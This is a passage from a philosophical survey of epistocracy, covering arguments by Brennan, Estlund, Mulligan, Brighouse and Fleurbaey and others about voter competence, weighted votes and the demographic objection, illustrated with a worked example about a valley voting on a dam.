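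A more basic challenge is that survey quizzes may not measure what good voting requires. The political scientists Lupia and McCubbins (2012) deny that failing the questions shows incompetence. A voter who has no idea how her representative voted on anything can often vote for her party and make the same choice she would if fully informed. A farmer who knows nothing about floods but copies the retired engineer next door decides this question as competently as the engineer does. Lupia argues in *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence* that the usual questions reflect what the people who write them think voters should know.

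Scores also depend on how researchers test people. On Econlib (2006), Caplan reports a study in which Markus Prior and Lupia found that people do better on political quizzes when they are paid for right answers or have more time. Low scores may therefore partly reflect a lack of effort. *Reconsidering the Construct Validity of “Political Knowledge”* finds that how people's knowledge of politics compares with their knowledge of other subjects depends heavily on which questions the researcher picks.

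Caplan objected to Lupia's main argument on Econlib (2009), replying that serious researchers have always known that quiz knowledge is neither necessary nor sufficient for voting well, and that they rarely discuss knowledge that voters must have. If people who know more tend to vote better, the surveys are still evidence about the public as a whole. But a voting exam treats certain knowledge as necessary, because anyone without it loses her vote. So the surveys support a general worry about voters better than they support any particular test of them.

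Better-informed voters might not get better government. Brennan expects an incompetent electorate to attract bad candidates as well as choose badly among them. But in *Is Voter Competence Good for Voters?*, Ashworth and Bueno de Mesquita mathematically model politicians who adjust their behaviour to the voters they face. In these models, politicians sometimes govern better and sometimes worse when voters become better informed or more rational.

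### What people lose under each form of epistocracy

Brennan's preferred remedy in 2011 was restricted suffrage, in which only people who show enough competence may vote. In *Return of the Philosopher King?* (2016), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he describes several alternatives, including Mill's plural voting and a veto that lets a body of competent people block laws an ordinary democratic legislature has passed. He also mentions a lottery whose winners must study before they vote, and a scheme that weights votes by quiz results while correcting for demographic differences.

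| Form | Who loses | What they lose | What they keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted suffrage | People who fail the test | Their vote | The right to speak and to try the test again |
| Plural voting | Everyone with a single vote | Part of their share of influence | A vote |
| Expert veto | Majorities that want a law the experts oppose | The power to pass that law | Equal votes in choosing the legislature |

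Suppose the valley has 1,000 voters. If it restricts suffrage and 100 of them lose the vote by failing a test, those 100 bear the whole loss, while the other 900 gain a little influence. If it adopts plural voting instead and gives the 100 best-informed people five votes each, there are 1,400 votes in all. The other 900 people keep their votes, but their combined share falls from 90 per cent to 64 per cent, so each of them loses some influence.

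A veto for experts leaves the votes equal, and it fits Brennan's idea that competence should stop bad decisions without making experts into bosses. A council of engineers could block an unsafe dam but could not make the valley build a safe one. The council could also stop the valley from demolishing an old dam that had become dangerous, so a veto protects people only when the danger comes from doing something new. If the farmers near the site held the veto instead, as the people most affected, they would probably also stop a dam they knew was unsafe, but they might stop a safe one that would flood their fields.

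All three forms need someone to decide who is competent, and that power can be abused. Brennan warns that a governing party might write an exam to exclude its opponents' supporters. Mulligan recalls the literacy tests of the American South under segregation, which officials made impossibly hard and gave only to black citizens. Mill wanted voters to know history and geography, but would not make this a condition of voting because he expected officials to judge it unfairly. Even without abuse, some social groups may pass an exam far more often than others, which is the basis of the demographic objection.

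Brennan thinks some workable form of epistocracy would probably do better than democracy, but says nobody can be sure, because nobody has tried the most promising ones. He suggests starting small, perhaps with a voting exam in one American state such as New Hampshire. He also claims that if democracy and epistocracy performed equally well, choosing either would be just. People who value equal votes for their own sake would disagree, since they would still have a reason to prefer democracy.

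### Mulligan's case for giving everyone a weighted vote

Mulligan wants to weight votes by competence too, but he thinks Brennan is wrong to shrink the electorate. His argument assumes a common-interest case.

He imagines a patient, Jones, who must choose between two treatments, only one of which will save his life. Jones consults four interns, who each have a 60 per cent chance of being right, and a specialist, who has a 75 per cent chance. If he gives all five doctors an equal vote and follows the majority, he survives 73.4 per cent of the time. If he ignores the interns and follows the specialist, he survives 75 per cent of the time. His best rule is to follow the specialist unless all four interns disagree with her, which raises his chances to 76.3 per cent. Jones therefore does better to give the interns some say than none, even though they are much worse judges than the specialist.

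The improvement is small with four interns, but it would be larger with more. Mulligan calculates that if 101 people judge independently and are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. A country that excludes its weaker voters therefore loses useful information, as long as those voters do better than chance.

Mulligan rejects exams partly because they would discourage people from voting. He also doubts that anyone knows what to ask, since it isn't clear how an exam should treat a brilliant economist who can't find Iraq on a map. He thinks education, Mill's favourite evidence, is the best simple proxy for competence, but he would rather estimate each person's competence by comparing her past votes with everyone else's. That method gets more accurate as more people vote more often, so a group that used it would have a reason to encourage voting.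 It would also have a reason to spend public money on educating its least competent voters, which Mulligan thinks is the most efficient way to improve the group's decisions.

Mulligan describes his plan as a modern version of Mill's, but it breaks one of Mill's conditions. Mill thought people would accept having less influence if they could understand the reasons for it. Mulligan would keep everyone's weight secret, perhaps as classified information, so that nobody could lord it over a neighbour. A farmer would know that her vote might count for less than an engineer's, but she could never find out whether it did or challenge the weight she was given. Her ballot would also be less secret, because the voting authority would have to record how she voted.

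The plan also protects the least competent voters less than it appears to. Mulligan says that one can always give the least competent voter one vote and scale up everyone else's, but this works only if everyone is right more than half the time. In his example of seven voters, two are right only a quarter of the time, so the best weights for them are negative. Their votes count against whatever they vote for, which is a stranger way to treat citizens than taking their votes away.

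Mulligan says he has no idea whether his system would produce better government than one person, one vote, and that only trying it could settle the question. He also leaves open how much of politics consists of people with a shared aim. Where people's interests conflict, a group that keeps losing votes because it wants something different could end up with a low weight, as though its members were bad judges.

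## Does either ground entitle anyone to more power?

Mulligan would give the retired engineer more votes than the farmer next door because the engineer is more likely to be right about the dam. Estlund thinks that even if the engineer is right, this doesn't explain why the farmer has to do what the engineer wants.

### Why being right doesn't make someone the boss

The usual argument for epistocracy is that some political decisions are better than others, some people are better at telling which, and those people should therefore have authority over everyone else. Many democrats deny that political questions have right answers, or that anyone knows the answers better than anyone else. Estlund thinks both denials fail. In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, he even assumes for the sake of argument that the wise would do what they think best for the whole country. He rejects only the step from knowledge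 to authority, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy.

On Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund rejects the principle that whoever knows best may make and enforce the laws. Under that principle, we could settle whether Catholics had a right to rule just by deciding whether Catholicism was true. If Catholics were powerful enough, only they would have to decide. He says the argument is no better when it is made for economists.

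A patient who follows a specialist's orders has usually chosen to, but Estlund points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that most people have never consented to the authority of their government. Political authority therefore needs some other basis. He proposes that nobody may have power over others without a justification that every "qualified" point of view could accept. A mistaken view can still qualify, but Estlund excludes some views, such as that of someone who rejects an arrangement because it doesn't make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies.

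Estlund doesn't say exactly which views qualify. In *Reply to Commentators* (2009), he also admits that he offers little positive argument for the requirement beyond presenting it as an extension of toleration. If a state may not impose the true religion on people who reasonably reject it, perhaps it may not impose rule by the true experts on them either.

Suppose a townsman doubts that the engineer is the best judge of the dam, because engineers tend to like building things. He may be wrong, but his doubt is reasonable, and under Estlund's requirement that is enough to block the engineer's extra votes. Estlund expects similar doubts to block extra votes for any proposed group of experts. He grants that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely. But his demographic objection is that a reasonable person could still suspect the educated minority of sharing some bias that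 cancels out the benefit of its education.

Caplan replied on Cato Unbound that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer to "what makes you boss?" than "because there are more of us." Estlund's later work offers an answer. A rule that gives engineers extra votes singles them out, so everyone else can ask "why them and not me?" Majority rule gives nobody extra votes, and the majority is just whoever happened to agree. So only the rule itself needs a justification, and Estlund thinks it is enough that majority rule would do better than choosing laws at random.

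Even that modest claim may be open to reasonable doubt. Mulligan argues that Estlund's objections to epistocracy would also rule out democracy and every other plausible arrangement. Estlund thinks democracy could beat random choice if citizens cared more about the common good, but he isn't sure whether reasonable people could disagree about how it has actually done.

The requirement also doesn't rule out some forms of epistocracy. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, imagines a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. The few who aren't know better. The Nazis would deny this, but Estlund doesn't count theirs as a qualified point of view, so his requirement doesn't stop the few from ruling. Estlund might accept that, but then he and the epistocrats disagree only about which views are bad enough to disqualify. Lippert-Rasmussen doubts that Estlund could easily explain why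 the view of someone with no information about an issue should still count as qualified.

### Taking power away from bad judges

Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy by arguing only that incompetent people shouldn't be bosses, not that experts should be. He calls this the anti-authority tenet in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*. In a 2011 comment on Econlib, he explained that the claim about experts justifies power, whereas his own undermines it.

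But Munn objects that anyone who fails an exam is still subject to the decisions of those who pass, and can ask "why them and not me?" The only answer is that those who pass judge better, which is a claim about who knows more. Lippert-Rasmussen argues that if being able to read improves voters' decisions, being unable to read makes them worse, so anyone who must accept one claim must accept the other.

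In a dissertation on Estlund's theory, Hall argues that reducing the power of the ignorant, unlike raising the power of experts, isn't open to qualified objections. This is plausible when the ignorance is extreme. People who could never agree on the valley's ten best judges might all agree that someone who thinks water flows uphill is a bad judge. But agreement is easier there because the gap in competence is large, and the gap between those who pass and those who fail shrinks as the exam gets harder.

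In his second defence, Brennan accepts, for the sake of argument, that reasonable people would object to any exam. Suppose one candidate would help the economy but undermine civil liberties, and the other would protect civil liberties but cause a recession. A voter could reasonably think that liberty matters so much more in this election that she doesn't need to know any economics, yet an exam with economics questions might exclude her. Epistocracy therefore violates Estlund's requirement, while universal suffrage violates Brennan's competence principle. Brennan thinks the second injustice is worse because it puts people's lives, liberty and property in the hands of bad judges. He adds that democracy may violate Estlund's requirement too, since wanting competent decision-makers is a reasonable objection to democracy.

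This argument is better than the reversal, but it makes the case for an exam depend on how much harm ignorant voters do. Estlund also worries that unequal votes would subject some people permanently to the rule of others. Brennan argues that anyone prepared to study could pass, but that would be less comforting to someone who had studied and kept failing than to someone who hadn't studied.

### When the choice of ruler changes the options

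Lippert-Rasmussen has a different reason for resisting expert rule, which would apply even if everyone agreed on who the experts were. The options open to a community can depend on who is choosing. For example, people may work harder to carry out a decision they helped to make.

Suppose the safest plan for the dam would be worth 100 to the valley if the residents willingly maintained the embankments and turned out for flood drills. The plan they would choose for themselves would be worth 80 with the same effort. If a panel of engineers imposes the safest plan, the residents do less and it is worth only 70. The valley would therefore have done better by voting, even if the engineers chose the best plan available to them.

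One could object that the residents ought to cooperate with the better plan. Lippert-Rasmussen agrees that it would be better if they did, but he doesn't think residents who fail to cooperate are necessarily being disobedient. They might accept the engineers' authority and want to do their part, yet be unable to make the same effort for a plan they didn't help make.

Lippert-Rasmussen calls the argument modest, and concedes that experts should perhaps rule where it doesn't apply. The argument also supports giving everyone a say more strongly than it supports giving everyone an equal say. If the residents would maintain the embankments as long as they each had a vote, the engineer could have five votes. And if having a say makes people work harder, the valley has most reason to give a say to the people whose work it needs, mainly the farmers below the dam. He doesn't draw this conclusion,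 but his argument gives some support to the stakes view.

*Authority and Expertise* argues that an expert's instructions can justify her authority only if they help people act on good reasons more reliably than they could alone. In a diverse society, many citizens have no reason to make a policy of obeying experts, and those who do have reason to obey different ones. The farmer may have good reason to trust the engineer next door, and the shopkeeper to trust the hydrologist in the city. Neither expert then has authority over the whole valley, though both can influence how its residents vote.

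### Persuasion and formal power

Brighouse and Fleurbaey also want experts to influence decisions through other people's votes, but for a different reason. They consider making power proportional to competence as well as stakes, and reject the idea because knowledge gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests. The hydrologist may not understand or care what the farmers need, and extra votes would give more weight to her priorities as well as her knowledge. If she explains her model instead, the farmers can use what she knows to pursue their own ends.

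They object to influence that comes from charisma, threats, manipulation, reputation, bribes or the extra leverage of large organised groups. They accept influence that comes from political skill or the ability to give reasons. Influence passes their test if voters have accepted publicly stated reasons after thinking about them, because it then becomes the voters' own.

It isn't clear how this test applies to people who take an expert's word. Few farmers can check a flood model, so most would believe the hydrologist because of her qualifications. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count reputation as illegitimate even when it comes from technical expertise. They could reply that "she predicted the last six floods" is a public reason that anyone can weigh. That seems right, but it makes the distinction between persuading people and impressing them much less clear.

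Estlund points out that everyone could instead contribute to a public discussion, after which only the wisest would vote. In the valley, the farmers would try to persuade a panel of engineers by explaining what they stood to lose, and the panel would decide. The panel might hear everything the voters would have heard. But if it was unconvinced or indifferent, it could flood the farms anyway, whereas a hydrologist without votes has to convince the farmers.

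The two objections to expert votes also differ in scope. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's has little force when everyone's interests coincide, so they allow that better-informed people might have more power in such cases, and a believer in the proportionality principle could give the engineer extra votes. Estlund's objection would still rule out those votes, because even if every household wants the dam if and only if it is safe, they may reasonably disagree about who can tell whether it is.

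### The threshold and the trustee

Brighouse and Fleurbaey distinguish moral competence from technical knowledge. Moral competence is the ability to recognise and promote one's own interests, and the ability and willingness to recognise and act on other people's. If power depended on it, each person's power would be proportional to both her stake and her moral competence. They reject this for most adults because they oppose ranking them by moral competence.

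They would instead set a threshold that people can defend in public, such as an age. Above the threshold, everyone counts as equally competent and only stakes affect their power. Below it, people hold part of their share, in proportion to their competence, and a trustee holds the rest. Suppose a fifteen-year-old on the flood plain has a stake that would give an adult ten votes, and the valley treats people of her age as six-tenths competent. She would cast six votes and her trustee would cast the other four.

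The trustee should be whoever is most likely to take correct account of the person's interests, and different decisions can have different trustees. Parents decide a lot about their children's lives, but they share control over schooling with teachers and other experts working for the state. Future generations can't vote, so the whole electorate should represent them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think that assuming people without children have no moral interest in the future would be insulting and might be self-fulfilling.

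Brighouse and Fleurbaey are wary of excluding adults. Prisoners keep a stake in many political decisions, especially those that will affect them after their release, so taking away their votes is usually unjustified. People with the most serious cognitive disabilities may be unable to assess their own interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think excluding them is unavoidable, even if it stigmatises them, but suspect that modern societies are too quick to exclude people with milder disabilities.

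The threshold is an important concession to the competence view. Below it, competence determines how many votes a person casts. Above it, adults are equal because there is no publicly acceptable way to rank them, which leaves open whether they should be equal if there were one. Mulligan's secret weights would at least spare people the humiliation of a public ranking. Brighouse and Fleurbaey could still object that nobody can publicly defend a weight that nobody may see, but this objection would not apply to every ranking.

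The concession is small in another respect, because for Brighouse and Fleurbaey competence affects who casts a person's votes but not how much her interests count. The fifteen-year-old's trustee is meant to cast her four votes in her interest. By contrast, when someone fails Brennan's exam, his share of power goes to everyone who passed, and they can use it as they like.

The trustee, however, gets votes as a kind of expert, because she is supposed to know another person's interests better than that person does. When the other person is six, few would question the trustee's authority. When he is sixteen, or an adult with a mild disability, reasonable people will disagree about whether he needs a trustee and who it should be. Estlund is inclined to defend excluding children, but he acknowledges that their exclusion poses an important challenge to his argument against epistocracy. Lippert-Rasmussen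 thinks it shows that most people already accept a moderate form of epistocracy without noticing.

A defender of the voting age can say that everyone starts out below it and nearly everyone gets past it, so it doesn't place one class of people under another for life. This is a good reply for children, but it doesn't help with lifelong disabilities, where Brighouse and Fleurbaey have to rely on the exclusion being unavoidable.

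### Why an exam can't test the will to vote well

Moral competence includes the willingness to do what is right, which is hard to test. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, starts from Brennan's *Against Democracy*, which describes a jury that can't follow the case and one that takes bribes, as well as the ignorant, irrational and bigoted ones. Brennan wants competent voters to reason well and know about current events and social science. Kogelmann objects that such voters could still vote for racial segregation, or to give themselves the property of people who had lost the right to vote. He concludes that competent voters must also know which policies are morally permissible and be motivated to vote accordingly.

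An exam can test knowledge and reasoning, including how well people reason about moral questions, which is some evidence of moral knowledge. But it can't test motivation, because someone who doesn't care about justice can say that he does.

An epistocrat might look for behaviour that usually goes with good motives, such as volunteering. Kogelmann replies that if volunteering earned people the vote, those who wanted power would start volunteering too, and it would stop being evidence of good motives. People might volunteer for hours every month to get one vote that almost certainly won't change the result, just as people already bother to vote despite those odds. Kogelmann thinks people vote mainly to express support for their side, much as sports fans cheer for a team, and some fans spend a lot of time and money on that.

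Epistocrats can also say that testing for motives is unnecessary because most voters already vote for what they think is good for the country. Brennan cites a large body of research for this. Kogelmann answers that many of the studies measured people's opinions and perceptions, not their votes. They did find that self-interest explained little, but party loyalty or prejudice often explained more. In one study, racial intolerance and political conservatism best explained why white Americans opposed busing children to other districts to integrate schools. Estlund relies on similar research when he argues that majorities often come to support oppressed minorities, so Kogelmann's criticism is a problem for him too.

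Kogelmann does reject one objection to Brennan, that a smaller electorate would vote more selfishly because each vote would be more likely to matter. In an experiment, some people who voted selfishly when they had a higher chance of deciding the result voted morally when that chance was one in eleven. Even a very restricted electorate would give each voter a much smaller chance than that.

The epistocrat's last option is to accept knowledgeable voters whatever their motives. They might be immoral or corrupt, but they wouldn't be ignorant, irrational or unable to follow the issues. Kogelmann compares this to preferring a car with two potentially fatal defects to a car with five, even though the two defects could cause accidents more often. He says nobody has enough evidence to tell which electorate would commit injustice more often.

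Kogelmann concludes that epistocracy is impossible to implement, which seems too strong, since democracies don't screen voters for good motives either. The argument works better against the idea that passing an exam entitles someone to power over others, because the exam doesn't test for good motives, which are part of what would justify that power. Weights based on stakes are less vulnerable to this objection, since Brighouse and Fleurbaey's proof that such weights lead to the best overall outcome assumes that people vote in their own interests. But a farmer's extra votes also affect his neighbours, and having a lot to lose doesn't make him care what happens to them.

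### Equal votes against both views

Estlund argues against epistocracy without defending equal votes. He calls equal voting a questionable ideal and isn't sure he would reject some familiar inequalities, such as Rhode Island voters having more power over the make-up of Congress than New York voters. He also denies extra votes to people who claim special insight because of their situation, including rural voters and victims of injustice. Others could reasonably suspect that the situation limits these people's judgement in some ways while improving it in others.

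The farmers therefore can't satisfy Estlund by claiming that they know more about the dam because they live below the site. Their better argument is that they have more to lose, which doesn't require comparing anyone's wisdom. If the shopkeeper asks "why them and not me?", he can accept the answer "your house isn't in the flood plain" without thinking less of himself. This answer works less well when the difference in stakes is small, or when measuring it requires a disputed theory of justice.

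Egalitarians object to extra votes on either ground. Christiano argues that people misjudge each other's interests, and so need equal votes as a visible sign of equality. This counts against extra votes for experts, who can be as biased as anyone, and against weighting votes by stakes, because whoever estimates the stakes may misjudge them.

Kolodny is more concerned with social rank. He thinks democracy matters because it is part of living together without anyone standing above or below anyone else. On this view, a neighbour with extra votes stands above you however wisely he uses them, whether he is an engineer who got them for knowing about dams or a farmer who got them for living below one.

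Kolodny holds that if anyone has a say, everyone should have an equal one. A lottery would also satisfy this principle, because it gives nobody a say. Estlund similarly argues that a coin toss is as fair as a vote. Someone who thinks the valley should vote on the dam instead of tossing a coin may well think that voters make better decisions than coins do. The voters' judgement would then be a reason to hold the vote, but not necessarily to give better judges more votes.

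Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that equal power disrespects people with much more at stake. This is a good answer to someone who values equal votes as a sign of respect, but it doesn't fully answer Kolodny, because the shopkeeper could agree that the farmers have more to lose and still object to their having more power than he does.

Weighting votes by stakes need not give anyone more power overall, because stakes change from one decision to the next. The farmers might have more votes on the dam and the shopkeeper more on parking in the high street. Estlund similarly suggests that a scheme giving extra votes to different factions in turn might be symmetrical over time. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that weights for competence could vary by issue too, with judges' votes counting for more on criminal justice and teachers' votes on schools. But people who aren't experts on any issue would never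 get extra weight this way, whereas everyone has a large stake in some decision.

Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula, however, the weights might not even out, because poorer people would get extra weight on most decisions. But Kolodny's objection seems weakest here, because a poor tenant with two votes hardly stands above a landowner with one vote and most of the land. People's standing relative to each other depends on much more than votes, so equal votes may do little to make them equals in a very unequal society.

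Defenders of equal votes also need an answer for the forty households who would lose their homes so that sixty others could save on electricity. They could give everyone a right not to lose a home without full compensation, and let everyone vote equally on the rest. But somebody would have to decide which losses deserve that protection. If the valley's residents decide by equal votes, the sixty households can vote the right down. If a court decides, a few judges have more power than everyone else, and they owe the residents the same kind of justification that Estlund demands of the engineer.

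## The demographic objection to rule by the knowledgeable, and the replies

Some social groups would pass a voting exam more often than others, and would end up with more than their share of the votes. The demographic objection is that this makes epistocracy unjust. One version is that it is unfair in itself for some groups to have too few voters. The other is that the imbalance leads to worse decisions, especially for the groups that lose votes.

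### Who would pass

In his blog post *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan accepts that on surveys of basic political knowledge, white people tend to know more than black people, the rich more than the poor, people with jobs more than the unemployed, and men more than women. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* adds that Hispanic Americans score lower than non-Hispanic whites. It traces the gaps to unequal access to the schools and workplaces where people pick up political knowledge, and to upbringings that teach some groups to expect a smaller role in politics.

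The gaps probably depend partly on which questions the researchers choose, so a better exam might shrink them. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that this is unlikely, because the political scientists who write the surveys already know about social disadvantage and try to allow for it. Brennan also expects companies to start coaching people for a voting exam, which better-off people could more easily afford.

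The effect of a gap in scores between groups depends on the pass mark. Suppose two groups are the same size and their scores follow bell curves with the same spread, but the better-schooled group's average is a third of a standard deviation higher. If 95 per cent of people pass, as in the exam Brennan imagines, about 97 per cent of the better-schooled group and 93 per cent of the other group get the vote. The electorate hardly changes, but two-thirds of the people who fail come from the less-schooled group. If only 9 per cent pass, the better-schooled group casts about 65 per cent of the votes.

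### Unfairness in itself

The simplest argument for the unfairness version is that people shouldn't lose the vote for lacking knowledge that injustice kept from them. A state that ran bad schools in one district and then took the vote away from people there for their ignorance would be penalising them twice.

An epistocrat could answer that the imbalance would be temporary because a better-informed government would soon improve the schools. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* replies that an exam would give the people who pass it a reason to leave the schools as they are. After the abolition of slavery in the United States, one legislator asked what would happen if a state made education a condition of voting and then failed to educate the people who had been enslaved. The voters wouldn't need to be especially selfish to let this happen, since they could keep their power by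 doing nothing. A voting age doesn't have this problem, because adults can't stop children from turning eighteen, even if they govern them badly.

This seems right about restricted suffrage. Mulligan hopes that weighting votes by competence would instead encourage a country to educate its least competent voters, but that depends on the better-educated caring more about good decisions than about their own share of influence.

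An epistocrat could also reply that only the quality of decisions matters, so it makes no difference which groups have the votes. Someone who thinks fairness matters for its own sake won't accept this, and the two sides may have few arguments left to offer each other. But this reply depends on epistocracy producing better decisions, which the epistocrat would have to show.

Brennan (2018), in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, denies that a concern for fair procedures leads to equal votes for everyone in the first place. His blog post adds that if an electorate must match the population to be fair, democracy isn't fair either. Richer people, ethnic majorities, the middle-aged and people with jobs generally vote at higher rates than others, even where voting is compulsory. He ranks eight systems by how little extra influence they give to advantaged voters:

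1. Enlightened preference voting, in which the government estimates what the public would want if it were fully informed
2. A lottery whose winners must prepare before they vote
3. Universal suffrage with compulsory voting
4. Universal suffrage with voluntary voting
5. Values-only voting, in which citizens choose the aims of government but not the means
6. An expert veto
7. Plural voting
8. Restricted suffrage

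Brennan is right that anyone who objects to every mismatch between voters and population must object to every real election. But one can object more narrowly that the law shouldn't take formal power from some groups more often than others. A poor woman who stays at home on polling day still has a vote and can threaten to use it next time against a party that treats her badly, which someone who lost the vote by failing an exam can't do.

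Brennan ranks restricted suffrage, the remedy he preferred in 2011, last, and Mill's plural voting just above it. So by his own ranking, the objection counts more against these two forms of epistocracy than against ordinary democracy, and his reply mainly defends the first two systems on the list.

### How selecting for knowledge can make decisions worse

In Estlund's example of a hidden bias, people who seek education are more racist than others, even after being educated, and their racism might cancel out the benefit of their education. He treats the familiar worry that privileged voters would favour themselves as a special case of this problem. Selfish voting tilts decisions only when the people with extra votes have different interests from everyone else, which wouldn't be so if educated people were a random sample of the population. Other differences could do damage even if nobody voted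 selfishly.

Ingham and Wiens generalise the argument in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*. They say epistocrats assume that if knowledge makes a person more likely to vote for the best option, then people who have the knowledge must be more likely to vote for it than people who don't. Ingham and Wiens accept the assumption that knowledge has this effect on a person, but deny that anything follows about how the two groups compare.

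Ingham and Wiens point out that "causation does not imply correlation", and they compare knowledge with statins, drugs that reduce the risk of heart disease. People who take statins may still have a higher risk than people who don't, because people usually start taking them when their risk is already high. In the same way, whatever leads some people to become knowledgeable may also affect how they vote, apart from the effect of the knowledge itself.

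An example invented for this report shows how this could happen. Suppose 4,000 people in the valley vote on which of two flood defences is safer. Sixty per cent of them have lived through a flood and remember where the water went. A thousand of the voters know enough hydrology to pass an exam, but only 300 of these have lived through a flood, because people who can afford a long education tend to live on high ground.

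| | Voters | Chance of being right | Expected correct votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pass, lived through a flood | 300 | 65% | 195 |
| Would pass, never in a flood | 700 | 42% | 294 |
| Would fail, lived through a flood | 2,100 | 60% | 1,260 |
| Would fail, never in a flood | 900 | 40% | 360 |

Knowing hydrology makes people who have lived through a flood five percentage points more likely to be right, and people who haven't two points more likely. Yet the people who would pass are right only 48.9 per cent of the time (489 out of 1,000), while the whole electorate is right 52.7 per cent of the time (2,109 out of 4,000). Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

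Majority voting magnifies this seemingly small gap. If the voters judge independently, a majority of all 4,000 would almost certainly choose the safer defence, while a majority of the 1,000 who pass would choose it only about a quarter of the time.

The example depends on a strong bias and a weak effect of knowledge. If the accuracies stayed the same and 60 per cent of the valley had still lived through a flood, the exam would make the average voter more accurate if more than about 47 per cent of those who passed had lived through one. It would also do so if knowing hydrology helped more. If people who passed were right 75 per cent of the time with flood experience and 55 per cent without it, they would be right 61 per cent of the time overall, compared with 56 per cent for the whole valley.

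Officials could also correct the imbalance if they knew about it. They could keep all 300 people who passed and had lived through a flood, and choose 200 of the other 700 at random, so that 60 per cent of the voters had flood experience. These 500 voters would be right 55.8 per cent of the time. Enlightened preference voting uses the same idea, reweighting informed people's answers to match the population.

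Estlund asks where a correction like this would stop. Officials might match the educated voters to the population by race, class and gender, and then by religion and sexual orientation if someone complained about those. But a doubter could still suspect that the corrected group contained a larger share of racists than the public, which nobody could realistically check. She might even suspect that some damaging trait goes with education without being able to say which. Estlund imagines, for example, that highly educated people turn out to be more sexually frustrated than others and so govern more puritanically. He thinks even vague doubts like this can be reasonable enough to rule out extra votes for the educated, since on his view power needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.

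The flood example gives these doubts some support, because officials who had carefully matched the electorate by race, class and gender might never have thought to ask who had been in a flood.

### Opportunity and motive

Ingham and Wiens describe two ways in which people who acquire more knowledge could tend to vote worse. One arises from unequal opportunities. Suppose members of a dominant racial group are more likely to go to university, and so to pass an economics exam. Suppose also that Party A is the better choice in an election, and Party B has a history of encouraging racial division. In the usual version of this example, prejudice leads members of the dominant group to vote for Party B.

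But the exam could do harm even if the people who passed it were not prejudiced and had no other special moral or intellectual failing. Members of the minority might distrust Party B so much that they would vote for Party A whichever was better. Or they might be more likely to work in unionised jobs, and vote for Party A because of its links with the labour movement. Either way, the exam would remove a lot of votes for the better party.

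The other source is motive, which would remain even if everybody had the same schooling. Almost anyone in an established democracy can find out what the candidates stand for, but few people bother, and some of them are looking for facts that confirm what they already think or help them win arguments. An exam on the candidates' positions would then select committed partisans over people who don't care much about politics. If partisans read the evidence with a bias, the people who passed might judge worse than the people who failed. Gibbons (2025), in *Are There Demographic Objections to Democracy?*, cites research suggesting that the best-informed people tend to be strongly partisan and that partisans are more prone to biased reasoning.

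Personality could matter too. Ingham and Wiens cite evidence that conscientious people get better grades and stay in education longer, and that in some political contexts they are also more conservative. In those contexts, they would be worse voters whenever the conservative option was the wrong one, though not in general.

Ingham and Wiens conclude that nobody has a reason to expect the average voter in an epistocracy to do better than the average voter in a democracy, so epistocracy isn't worth serious consideration as a practical proposal. They don't conclude that epistocracy would make worse decisions. To find out, someone would have to compare how often informed and uninformed people vote for the best option, and people disagree about which option that is. They think Brennan overstates the objection by treating it as a prediction that epistocracy would do worse, and that Estlund understates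 it by saying only that a reasonable person might accept it.

Their conclusion seems a little too strong, because some of their examples depend on which party happens to be right. If educated people lean towards Party B for reasons unrelated to its merits, the lean makes them less accurate when Party A is better and more accurate when Party B is. If each party is better about half the time, these effects roughly cancel out over many elections, and the benefit of knowledge remains. So an epistocrat who knew nothing about these leanings could still expect a small gain on average.

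Biased reasoning is more of a problem, because it makes people worse judges regardless of which party is better. The objection is strongest where knowledgeable people also tend to have a trait like this, and the research on partisans is some evidence that they do. That research doesn't show that the bias is large enough to outweigh the benefit of knowing more.

### Where the objection doesn't apply

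One worry is that the argument counts against all experts. Ingham and Wiens reply that it applies only when competence goes with other traits that make people's decisions worse. Engineers differ from the public in many ways, but few of these differences affect which of two bridge designs they would choose. When there is a known danger, such as a conflict of interest, officials can exclude the engineers concerned.

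In the valley, this leaves the hydrologist free to judge how likely the dam is to fail. Whether to build it is a different kind of question, because people's backgrounds affect how they weigh cheap electricity against the loss of a farm. A group chosen for its knowledge of hydrology could weigh them quite differently from everyone else.

The philosopher Claudio López-Guerra's enfranchisement lottery can escape the objection too. Before each election, a lottery picks a random sample of the population, and only those people may vote, after exercises that improve their competence. If everyone in the sample takes part, the voters differ from the public only in being better informed. In the flood example, a typical sample of 1,000 would include 600 people who had lived through a flood. If the training gave all 1,000 the knowledge needed to pass the exam, they would be right 55.8 per cent of the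 time.

According to Ingham and Wiens, Brennan's 2018 version requires the winners to pass a test as well as take part, which brings the problem back. Suppose the test's wording makes half the people with flood experience fail, even though they know the material, while everyone else passes. The remaining 700 voters would be right 51.9 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the whole valley without training. Brennan's 2020 post mentions only the exercises and payment for doing them. Without the test, there is a good reply to this version of the objection, provided the payment is large enough for nearly everyone to take part.

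### Brennan on harm to the disadvantaged

Brennan (2018) argues that the claim about bad results doesn't apply to some forms of epistocracy, and that for the others it relies on questionable empirical assumptions. He mainly questions the assumption that people vote selfishly. If voters mostly choose what they think is good for the country, an electorate with too many rich white men needn't govern for their benefit.

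Brennan's reply is a fair one to anyone who thinks privileged voters would enrich themselves at everyone else's expense, though Kogelmann's criticism of the research on voters' motives weakens it. But even if Brennan is right about motives, his reply doesn't answer Estlund's version of the objection or Ingham and Wiens's, because neither depends on voters being selfish. In the flood example, for instance, all the voters want the valley to be safe.

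Well-meaning voters may also not know what other people need. *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy* argues that privileged people already face particular obstacles to understanding, and that excluding disadvantaged groups would make these worse. It adds that officially labelling people incompetent would lead others to take their contributions to public discussion less seriously, even if they kept their right to speak. The argument requires only that others shouldn't discuss what is good for a person without her, even if she isn't the best judge of her own interests.

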